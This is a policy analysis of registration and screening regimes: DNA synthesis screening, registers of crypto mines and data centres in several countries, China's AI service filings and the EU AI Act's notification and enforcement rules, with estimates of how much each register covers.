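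If 80% of sellers screen orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones, a seller picked at random will stop a dangerous order 72% of the time. Assuming each result is independent, a buyer who tries three sellers has a 63% chance that at least one will fill the order and a 98% chance that at least one will stop it. A buyer who is only refused can keep trying, so screening is far more useful if sellers also report the attempt and the FBI acts before another delivery arrives. Direct reporting may therefore be the most important part of the 2026 policy.

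The calculation assumes that the buyer doesn't know which sellers are careless. Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve this uncertainty, but that conflicts with the usual advice to publish a register. Researchers need a public list of certified suppliers to know where they may buy, but the list also helps a malicious buyer work out which sellers aren't certified. If a country passed a binding law requiring every seller to be certified, the conflict would largely disappear there.

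Each seller also sees only its own orders, much as each Belgian fertility clinic saw only its own patients. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries that someone could spread purchases over several suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage by *Science*). A shared record of orders might reveal this, but it would also reveal what companies are researching. The 2026 policy also covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories, and manufacturers may choose whether to offer trade-ins.

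Artificial intelligence could make sequence screening less reliable, because most software looks for resemblance to known threats and AI can help design sequences that look different but work similarly. NTI wants NIST to include AI-designed sequences when it tests screening software.

### The cost to legitimate research

Screening costs sellers money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a paying customer. Gammack complains that a company that skips screening may win the business instead. This helps explain why sellers have asked for regulation, which would impose the same burdens on their competitors. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture.

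Almost every flagged order will come from an honest customer. If ten of every million orders were malicious, and the software caught nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it would flag about 10,000 innocent orders, or more than 1,100 for each malicious one it caught. If each took an employee two hours to resolve, the work would occupy about 11 full-time employees for a year. The real figures are unknown, but when malicious orders are rare, most of the staff time spent on screening goes to false alarms. Better software, and quick approval for researchers whom sellers have already checked, would probably save more time than weaker rules.

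Pathogen laboratories face a similar burden. The presidential order behind Tier 1 (copy on CustomsMobile) mentions concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations withdrew from the select agent register. Those that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, though some may have decided this because keeping them had become too much trouble.

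Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports DNA screening but points out that people can modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She would also like more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too. NIST has 340 days to help put the screening policy into effect, but its duties depend on available funding.

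## Cryptocurrency mines and data centres: existing registers of large computing sites

Large computing sites are much harder to hide than a vial or a strand of DNA. A cryptocurrency mine or data centre is a building full of processors that constantly uses a lot of electricity, which is normally metered. Several governments already keep registers of these sites, so their experience is the closest precedent for a register of large computing projects.

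### How a mine differs from an AI training site

Bitcoin mining machines compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Each machine makes its own guesses and hardly needs to communicate with the others, so an owner can split 1,000 machines between 50 garages without losing much income. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly over very fast links, so developers usually keep the chips close together.

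Mines can also be tiny. In recent raids around Tehran, the authorities found an average of 14 machines per site, which would draw about 50 kilowatts (kW). The largest AI training sites draw hundreds of megawatts (MW), thousands of times as much. Mines are easier to move than a large AI cluster, which would need another building with a huge power connection. Iranian inspectors report that some miners relocate soon after a raid, according to Particle.news' *Iran Escalates Raids and Bounties on Illegal Bitcoin Mines as Grid Strains*.

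A register that misses most mines might therefore still find most AI training sites. But mines are easier to regulate in one respect, because a mining machine can do little except mine, while a data centre can be used to train a model one week and run it for customers the next. Power records can show that a building is full of busy processors, but not what they are being used for.

### Finding a mine from its electricity use

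Cryptocurrency miners use electricity at an unusually steady rate. A representative of Kazakhstan's cryptocurrency-mining industry told Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026) that this benefits power producers. It also helps inspectors find hidden mines. For example, a furniture workshop that uses as much power at night as during the day is worth inspecting.

Grid engineers can also look for people who bypass the meter. Suppose a substation sends 10 MW into a district, the customers' meters add up to 8 MW, and the cables should lose about 0.5 MW. Someone is probably taking the other 1.5 MW without paying. Engineers can then measure the power going to individual streets to narrow the search.

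These methods fail if the power company is helping the miner, or if the site makes its own electricity. *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*, a 2026 article, mentions a lawsuit in which the civil rights organisation NAACP accused the AI company xAI of running gas turbines without a permit at a data centre in Mississippi. A site powered by its own turbines may hardly show up in the grid's records, although gas suppliers and neighbours may notice it.

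### Three countries' rules for miners

| Country | Who must come forward | What legal miners must do | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Companies and sole traders register; individuals are exempt up to 6,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month | Report their coins every month and pay tax | Removal from the register; confiscation, fines and prison in 2026 bills |
| Kazakhstan | Mining companies need a licence | Have their machines checked and buy power through a state platform | Disconnection and prosecution |
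| Iran | Miners need a licence | Pay a tax on their electricity and sell their coins to the central bank | Raids and seizure of machines |

### Russia: one register and three estimates of coverage

Russia's Federal Tax Service has kept a register of cryptocurrency miners since November 2024. Individuals are exempt if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month, which is enough to run only two or three modern machines non-stop. However, someone with 20 machines could stay under the limit by spreading them across about eight relatives' homes.

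By early 2026, 1,512 miners and 172 operators of sites that host other people's machines had registered, according to Klerk's *ФНС взялась за серых майнеров*. Denis Kuzmichev, a tax official, told the outlet that he divides miners into three groups. White miners register and pay tax, grey miners pay for their electricity but haven't registered, and black miners presumably steal theirs.

Officials and journalists have given very different figures for how many miners are missing:

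- The tax service expects about 1,500 more to join, which would put coverage at roughly 50%.
- Ivan Chebeskov, the deputy finance minister, said in June 2025 that only 30% of miners had registered, as crypto.news reported. With 1,500 on the register, that would mean about 5,000 miners in all.
- The Russian agency SIA, in *Конец «серой» зоны*, gives a presumed total of 300,000 miners, which would put coverage at 0.5%.

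None of these figures comes with a method, so it is safe to conclude only that many miners are missing from the register. The figures probably count different things, since the tax service may include only the grey miners it hopes to persuade, while the 300,000 may include many people with one or two machines who don't have to register. Ultramining's *30% of Russian Miners Registered Officially* (2025) reports that Chebeskov was still saying 30% in October 2025, so his figure looks more like a rough impression than a count.

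The tax service compares the two registers with miners' monthly returns, which Kuzmichev says makes it hard to submit false information. In July 2025 Russia added a register of mining equipment to help identify miners' power use (The Block, *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners*, 2025). Since mid-2026 registered miners have also had to supply their internet addresses or risk losing their registration, according to the consultancy Acsour. These measures mostly check miners who have already registered.

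Grey miners have some reasons not to register. The government has banned mining in several regions to save electricity, and in 2026 it extended the bans to Moscow and the surrounding region until the end of 2032 (CNews' *В Москве запретили заниматься майнингом* (2026)). If a region bans mining, the authorities already have the details of every miner who registered there. However, the finance ministry has been planning an amnesty for machines imported through unofficial channels, which could encourage miners to register.

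The register shrank for the first time in 2026. It lost 375 participants in nine months, 65% of them at their own request, according to RB.ru's *Рынок майнинга в России начал охлаждаться*. Some may have stopped mining because of the bans or poor profits, and others may have gone back to mining without registering.

It is also unclear when heavier penalties will apply. SIA describes criminal liability as already in force, but in May 2026 the energy ministry was still hoping for progress on it that year, according to Vedomosti's *Минэнерго намерено ускорить введение уголовного наказания за незаконный майнинг* (2026). The government's March 2026 bill proposed fines of up to 1.5 million roubles for unregistered mining, and up to five years in prison for groups or very large operations. An earlier bill proposed smaller fines for mining in banned regions, and confiscating the equipment. Confiscation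 is probably the better deterrent for a big mine, because the loss grows with the number of machines, while fines are capped.

Prosecutors can already use other laws against illegal mines. CNews' *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма* (2026) reports that a company founded by a Krasnoyarsk politician ran an illegal mine disguised as a bee farm in a forest. The authorities froze his and his business partner's property as part of a damages claim.

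In September 2026 the competition authority drafted a ban on running a mining site while also producing or transmitting electricity (RuNews24, *Конец нелегальному майнингу*, 2026). The authority aims to stop miners passing their costs on to ordinary customers. The ban could also make mines easier to detect, because a power company that owns a mine has little reason to report what its own records show.

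### Kazakhstan: no licence, no legal power

Kazakhstan's financial monitoring agency, as quoted by CryptoRank, says a miner needs a licence, an equipment check and a power contract. The state also keeps a register of mining machines and has special rules for connecting mines to the grid. Officials can compare these records, and the power contract gives miners a practical reason to apply.

Kazakhstan cracked down on illegal mines in early 2022, when its grid was short of power. In three days in February, officials stopped 34 illegal sites that together used 202 MW (Kazakhstan Prime Minister's office's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*). That is about 6 MW per site, which is enough for a grid company to notice. The number of closed mines soon reached 106, including 55 that shut down voluntarily (The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Kazakhstan Shuts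 Down 106 Crypto Mining Farms*, 2026).

Bagdat Musin, then a minister, estimated that illegal mining used more than 1,000 MW. If he was right, the three-day operation found at most a fifth of it. It is unclear how he reached the figure, and as a minister facing power cuts, he had an interest in blaming others for them. There seems to be no good estimate of the illegal share in 2026.

Tying licences to electricity didn't stop every illegal mine. In East Kazakhstan, investigators found that power companies had bypassed the state platform and diverted electricity to miners for two years. Cryptonewz's *Kazakhstan Authorities Bust $16.5M Illegal Power Scheme for Crypto Miners* reports more than 50 megawatt-hours, but that much electricity would be worth only a few thousand dollars. The outlet probably meant 50 MW, which over two years would come to about 876,000 megawatt-hours. The $16.5 million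 in the headline would then imply a plausible price of about two cents per kWh.

Kazakhstan had 78 registered mining companies in 2026, the most since late 2023. Only 35 of them had their own data centres, and the other 43 kept their machines in data centres owned by others (Orda's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners*), so the number of registered companies does not show how many sites there are. Licensed miners produced about 3,400 bitcoins in 2024 and 2,300 in 2025, but output is also a poor measure of the register's coverage because miners worldwide compete for a limited supply of new coins.

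Since August 2026, miners have been able to buy electricity directly from producers if they own a data centre of at least 150 MW, have no tax debts and meet other conditions (Orda's *Electricity in Exchange for Crypto*). The scheme rewards only a few giant companies for staying within the law. The industry representative who spoke to Interfax-Kazakhstan complains that strict rules already make it very hard to enter the market.

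### Iran: cheap electricity and hidden machines

Iran legalised mining under licence in 2019, but licensed miners give up much of the benefit of the country's subsidised electricity. According to CoinGeek, an illegal miner needs only about $1,324 of power to mine a bitcoin, a tiny fraction of the coin's price. The government also orders mines to stop when power runs short, and licensed mines are the easiest to find.

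Fortune (2021) reported that about 85% of cryptocurrency mining in Iran was unlicensed. The country's 50 licensed centres used 209 MW, so if the percentage refers to electricity, total use was about 1,400 MW. More recently, Akbar Hasan Beklou, who runs Tehran province's electricity distributor, said that Iran had over 427,000 machines using more than 1,400 MW, and that 95% of them were illegal. If both estimates are right, the licensed share fell from about 15% to 5%.

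There are good reasons to doubt Beklou's figures. Dividing 1,400 MW by 427,000 machines gives 3.3 kW each, which is about what one modern machine uses. Someone may have calculated one number from the other, and if so, their consistency isn't evidence that either is right. Distributors also have a motive to blame miners for blackouts.

An independent estimate is much lower. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance puts Iran's share of world Bitcoin mining at 0.2%, down from as much as 7% in 2021 (Cryptonewz's *Iran Offers Rewards for Reporting Illegal Crypto Mining Amid Power Shortages*). If 1,400 MW were 0.2% of the total, the world's miners would need roughly 700,000 MW, more than the average electricity use of the United States, so at least one estimate must be badly wrong. Cambridge relies on location data from groups of miners who pool their work, so it will miss Iranians who disguise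 their internet connection. The true figure is probably between the two.

Iranian officials have searched hard for illegal mines, even using spies to find machines in homes and mosques. The state utility, Tavanir, offers a reward of about $24 for a tip-off. By one count in 2021, Tavanir had found 5,380 illegal mines and seized 216,758 pieces of hardware, Forkast reported. The recent raids in Tehran province closed 104 sites and took about 1,465 machines, or 0.4% of the illegal machines that Beklou believes exist. Inspectors have also found forged industrial meters, and machines on factory production lines with subsidised power (Traders Union's *Iran launches nationwide raids to protect power grid from miners*). In June 2026 a deputy energy minister still voiced frustration at the problem, according to The National (2026).

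### Texas and the abandoned federal survey

Texas registers only very large mines. Under a 2023 state law and a rule the Public Utility Commission adopted in November 2024, a mine that needs more than 75 MW from the state's main grid must register its location, ownership and expected demand, and renew the entry each year. The commission can fine an operator up to $25,000 a day for failing to register, or about $9 million over a year. That is probably enough to make operators register, because registering costs very little. A mine of that size can't connect to the grid without the utility knowing, so the commission can also compare its register with the utilities' lists of large customers. There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of how many mines have failed to register.

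The federal government had less success. In early 2024 its energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), began a compulsory survey of miners under an emergency procedure, without the usual public consultation. Two mining companies sued, arguing that the survey was rushed and invasive, according to Laila Kearney of Reuters. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. EIA then withdrew it and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

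EIA has moved slowly since then. In March 2026 it launched three pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA (2026)). It identified 196 companies and asked each for figures on at least one data centre, so a company with 20 sites could report on just one. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that answers are voluntary because it used a simplified approval process that allows only voluntary surveys.

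EIA planned to finish its pilots by 30 September 2026 and then develop a compulsory survey, this time with public comment (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026)). The emergency procedure was supposed to save time, but more than two years after the lawsuit EIA was still asking for volunteers. The case ended without a ruling on whether EIA could run a compulsory survey of miners through the normal procedure. EIA already runs compulsory surveys of power producers, so it should have useful figures to check miners' answers against.

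### The European data-centre database

In the European Union, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report to a European database every year. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The first deadline was 15 September 2024, and later reports are due each 15 May (EUDCA). Operators must give each site's name, owner, location, energy use and water use.

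By June 2025 only 770 data centres had reported for the first round, out of an estimated 2,199, or 35%. These figures come from the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by outside consultants. Participation varied enormously:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
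| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries supplied no usable data. One of them, Estonia, gave only ranges for three sites.

The 35% is a rough guide to how many operators obeyed the law. The consultants took most of the estimated totals from Data Center Map, a commercial website where operators choose whether to list themselves. Many private data centres may be missing from it, so true coverage may be lower. But the totals also include sites below 500 kW, which don't have to report, and this makes coverage look lower than it is. Only 608 of the 770 were known to be above the threshold. Counting only those 608, coverage would be about 55% if half of the 2,199 were above the threshold, and about 35% if four-fifths were.

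The consultants couldn't match the two lists site by site, which would have given a better estimate, because the data they received was anonymous and gave only the country of each site. They therefore couldn't tell which of the listed data centres had reported. No national government could supply a complete count of the data centres in its territory.

Many operators had a reasonable excuse in the first year. They needed an identification number from their national authority before they could report, and in September 2024 most authorities had no process for issuing one (Dietrich (2024), in *EED reporting limps out of the gate*). Companies that rent space to other firms often couldn't see how much work their customers' servers were doing. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the study, says this mainly affects data about the computing equipment, and that operators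 can more easily supply basic figures such as electricity use (Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*).

Some of the data that did arrive was clearly wrong. A few operators reported that their computers used more energy than the whole building. The average reported site had about 17 MW of computing equipment, although half had less than 1.3 MW. Even allowing for sites that left the question blank, that average implies a total of about 12,000 MW, which is as much as the entire EU's capacity in 2025, according to *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand*, a Reuters report carried by Energy Connects. A few people probably entered the wrong units, which an automatic check could have caught immediately.

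It is hard to tell how much later reporting rounds have improved. The database shows 20.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity use for 2025, up 26% on the year before (Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*), but part of the rise may come from more sites reporting. These figures imply about 16 TWh for 2024. The Commission estimates that all EU data centres used about 68 TWh that year (iEnergeia), so the database would cover about 24% of the total. If "2025" refers to the reporting round, which covered energy used in 2024, the share would be closer to 30%. Small exempt sites account for some of the gap. In September 2026 the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* also reported continuing problems with the data, including disputes over confidentiality.

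Operators seem to face few consequences for not reporting. The Green Web Foundation, a campaign group, wrote after the first round of reporting that it knew of none. Publicity can't do much either, because a 2024 regulation stops the Commission and national governments from publishing figures for individual data centres. The group Lighthouse Reports investigated this secrecy in *Data Centre Silence* (2026) and has filed a complaint under an international treaty on access to environmental information. Even in the relatively open Netherlands, it found public electricity figures for only 44 of 186 large data centres (TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*).

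The Commission now wants to use the database to give each data centre a public energy label, graded from A to G. The first labels should appear in August 2027, unless the European Parliament or national governments object, and a review due by the end of 2028 will consider audits of the data (Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026)). If customers and lenders come to expect a label, they will notice when a data centre doesn't have one.

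### What went with higher coverage

Germany and the Netherlands already had national reporting laws with earlier deadlines, and according to Dietrich they were the exceptions to a general decision not to enforce the first EU deadlines. The two countries produced 420 reports from an estimated 648 data centres, or 65%. The other 25 countries produced 350 reports from 1,551 data centres, or 23%.

This doesn't prove that national laws or enforcement caused the difference. Germany also requires reports from data centres above 300 kW, so it collected some reports that other countries didn't ask for. Its share falls to 57% if only the 262 sites known to be above 500 kW are counted, which is still high. France reached 50% without being one of Dietrich's exceptions. Ireland's low figure may be due more to its authorities than its operators, because the authorities struggled to set up a system for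 collecting the data.

Iran's licence costs miners much of their profit, and only a small share of its mining is licensed. Years of raids don't appear to have made up for the weak incentive to apply. Miners in Kazakhstan have a better reason to apply because they need a licence to get power legally. This seems sensible, but without a recent estimate of illegal mining there is no way to tell whether most mining there is licensed. Large unregistered mines in Texas should also be easy to find through utilities, but nobody has published the result of such a check.

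A fairer test would follow the same countries over time. If the Commission published its table for each reporting round, researchers could see whether participation rose faster in countries that had started to fine operators than in those that hadn't. They would also need better totals, which they could start to compile from electricity companies' lists of large customers.

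## China and the European Union: filing and notifying AI models

A register of data centres can show where the processors are, but not which AI models they train. China and the European Union instead make companies report their models or the services built on them. China reviews chatbots and similar services before the public may use them. The EU requires developers of the largest models to report them, and can investigate and fine developers that don't.

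### Two filings for one chatbot

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), started with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which video or news story a user sees next. Its rules on them came into force on 1 March 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A company must file its algorithm within ten working days after launch if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This part of the system resembles ordinary registration, because the company can file when the service is already running.

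In January 2023 the CAC extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis" software, which generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The agency publishes the filings in batches. ChinaZ's *网信办发布第四批深度合成服务算法备案信息* (2024) reproduces one batch. Each entry gives the algorithm's name, the company, the product, a sentence about its use and a filing number. For example, the online retailer Vipshop filed an algorithm that shows how clothes would look on a model, and the phone maker vivo filed the language model behind its assistant. The public entries don't include the size of the model, the compute used to train it or any test results.

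A stricter procedure followed in August 2023, when interim measures on generative AI took effect. A generative AI product now needs two filings, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The company files the algorithm with the national CAC and the service through the CAC's provincial office. The provincial office handles the application first, and the national CAC publishes a list of the services that complete the process.

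The company must carry out a security assessment before applying. The benchmark is the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining socialist values to discrimination and breach of copyright. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

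Two more sets of questions test when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions the company has marked as forbidden, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Without the second limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics or history.

A thousand questions are enough to measure an average quite accurately. A model that really gave acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of scoring at least 90%. The bigger problem is that the company writes the questions and can adjust the model until it passes, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would answer questions that nobody thought of.

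Companies that build on someone else's filed model, such as the maker of a travel app that sends users' questions to a filed chatbot model, register with the local cyberspace office instead of going through the harder national procedure. Live apps must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

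### Filing as a licence

China's filing process for generative AI is a licence in practice, although the Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Officials review the tests and can withhold the number that a public service needs. In February 2026, Beijing's officials said that individual guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Simply recording an entry would not take that long, which supports the view that the process is more than registration.

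The CAC announces successful filings but doesn't appear to publish refusals, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate, although they can for the American pathogen programme. Some refused companies presumably correct their model and try again, while others give up.

Other officials have begun to use the filing numbers. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry issued new network permits for several iPhone models on 29 September 2026, and that the records now list the filing numbers of the AI models on each phone. If the ministry made filing numbers compulsory, a phone maker could not sell a handset with an unfiled assistant, however small the fine for not filing.

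The iPhone case also shows how a foreign company can enter the market. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the filing for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on 8 July 2026, and Alibaba has said that its Qwen model will provide some of the features. Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616. If officials logged the application on that date, 16 June 2025, Apple waited almost 13 months, far longer than the average in Beijing. A foreign developer that wants to offer its own model directly faces the same political content tests. The interim measures also let the CAC have network operators block foreign services that break the rules.

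### How many services have filed

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national procedure, and another 955 applications had registered locally, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give earlier totals.

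| End of | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, while the national procedure produced 133 filings. Local registration, the lighter route, now handles most new entries and leaves the CAC more time for new models.

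The totals count services, so they don't show how many models or companies China has. One company can file several services, and hundreds of apps can share a model. The totals also don't show what share of the services that should file have done so, because nobody has published an independent estimate of how many should.

The nearest thing to a second list comes from the CAC's own enforcement. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first stage of a 2026 campaign, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of entries on the two lists combined. These numbers can't be used to estimate coverage, because many of the products may have broken rules on content, others may have been tiny chatbots that users made on a larger platform, and some may have had a filing number. Still, the figure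 suggests that a great deal of AI in China reaches the public without anyone checking it properly first.

### Finding and removing unfiled services

The CAC relies heavily on sweeps. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first stage targeted unfiled models, among other problems. The CAC's Shanghai office got 15 large platforms, including the shopping site Pinduoduo and the video site Bilibili, to search for unfiled AI products and for adverts and tutorials promoting them. The platforms also looked for tools that clone faces or voices without permission. By June 2025 they had blocked or removed more than 820,000 items, acted against over 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents.

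These figures measure effort and don't show what share of the unfiled products the platforms caught. Posts are also much easier to replace than fertility clinics.

According to Mondaq, local penalties in China mostly concern unsafe content and missing filings. The best-known cases tend to involve content. In June 2025, for instance, Shanghai's office summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with fictional characters, because some of the chats were vulgar. It is harder to find a large, named company that officials punished only for failing to file. Big companies may all have filed, or officials may settle such cases quietly.

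The fines are small. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a company that ignores an order to file, or commits a serious breach, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). A company expecting to earn a million yuan from an unfiled app would accept that fine even if it were certain to pay. Losing access to customers is a larger penalty, and app stores can impose it quickly. Shortly before the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store.

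An unfiled service is also fairly easy to find, since it has to advertise to attract users. App stores and platforms can ask for a filing number, and local offices can check that an app uses a filed model. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a similar approach, in which governments would require businesses to use only registered models. Customers would then have a reason to ask for proof of registration, and an unregistered developer would lose customers even if no inspector found it. McKernon and colleagues don't want their register to include a licence, though, so developers would face pressure from customers to register but wouldn't need approval.

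### Models that China's filings omit

The interim measures apply only to services for the public in China, so a company that uses its own model only internally, or a university that uses one for research, doesn't have to file it. This exemption spares many harmless projects from filing, but a model can be dangerous before its developer offers it to anyone. A company could train an extremely capable model and use it to write software or design further models without ever appearing on the CAC's list.

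The tests also concentrate on the content of a model's answers. They are a reasonable way to find a chatbot whose answers insult minorities or criticise the Communist Party, which is evidently one of the CAC's main aims, but they are much less suited to finding out whether a model can break into a computer network or escape its developer's control. A filing number therefore gives little information about those dangers, even though officials checked the service before issuing it.

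New rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect in July 2026. One of the services that filed in September and October was meant for human-like interaction, and it used the existing national procedure. There is no sign of a separate register for such services.

### Europe's two-week deadline

The EU's AI Act has one rule for very capable models and another for sensitive uses of AI. The first covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and particularly those that pose "systemic risk". The *General FAQ* from the European Commission, the EU's executive, says the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks.

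The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission runs from the day the model passes the threshold or, if earlier, the day it becomes known that the model will pass it. For example, if a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will last 90 days at a constant speed, the run will cross the threshold on day 30. The developer knows this when it makes the plan, so the two weeks start then. The Commission may therefore learn of a model long before its release.

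The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to keep training or release the model. But if the model has systemic risk, the developer must continually test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

A developer can contest its status in the notification. It might show, for example, that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP performs far worse than the leading models because its training data were poor. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer who ignores them while waiting for the answer is taking a risk.

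The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold but just as capable as those above it, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, also lets it act when it discovers a model that the developer should have reported but didn't. After six months, the developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment if it has new evidence. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

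### No public list

The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, according to the text of the Act at activeMind.legal. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public list or official count of notifications, so outsiders could not check whether a model was missing.

The list could be fairly long. Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission had not promised to raise it despite requests from experts and governments. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, which could delay some entries.

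A different duty gives a better idea of how developers respond to self-declaration. Every provider of a general-purpose model, even one below 10^25 FLOP, has to publish a summary of its training content, so researchers can look for these summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in early August and another 20 models that, by its assessment, should have had one. Coverage was therefore 66%, excluding older models.

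The true share may be lower. Later that month the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If each company had at least one model without a summary, and the 39 summaries the researchers found were the only ones published, at most about 57% of models would have summaries. The researchers apparently didn't know about some developers, as we would expect from the earlier two-list example.

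Developers that haven't published summaries may still be notifying the Commission of their largest models. A summary can expose a developer to claims from copyright owners, whereas a notification goes only to officials. But Bertuzzi quoted an official in March as saying that larger providers, which are the most likely to have models above the threshold, had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

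### A database that has not really started

The Act also requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as sorting job applications, marking exams or controlling borders, to enter them in an EU database before selling them. Most of the database will be public, but systems for police and border forces will go into a restricted section. Registration depends on how a system is used, so a small program that rejects job applicants may need an entry while a much larger general-purpose model doesn't.

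Companies don't have to comply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that a 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for most sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The first deadline is a year away, and there is no sign that many companies are using the database.

The Commission had also wanted to reduce registration itself. Its help desk describes a proposal to ease the burden for systems that do only a minor task in a sensitive area, such as a program that tidies the layout of job applications without ranking them. The outcome of this proposal is less clear than that of the delay. It affects enforcement as well as paperwork, because providers themselves decide whether their systems do only a minor task. Unless they record that decision in a database, officials cannot find and dispute it,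 or distinguish a provider that wrongly exempted itself from one the rules never covered.

National authorities will have to enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their central contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### The Commission's first requests

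On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If it could save €30 million by hiding a model, the fine would deter it as long as the chance of paying it was above 5%. A start-up with a turnover of €200 million could be fined at most €15 million, so the fine alone would not outweigh the same saving even if the start-up were certain to be caught. Young AI companies often spend far more on training than they earn. For them, exclusion from the European market matters more than the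 fine.

Edwin Weijdema, a manager at the software company Veeam, expects the AI Office to issue more orders than large fines in its first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he says having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, so the earlier date is more likely. The AI Office sent one set of questions, on safety, security and outside testing, to some of the most advanced developers. It sent the other set to companies that had neither published a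 training summary nor joined its informal talks.

The AI Office's approach is very close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The office promised that for the first year it would work with developers who had signed its code of practice and treat any gaps in their compliance as honest. It then sent formal questions about summaries to developers who had not cooperated. If the answers are inadequate, it can test the models itself, and a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

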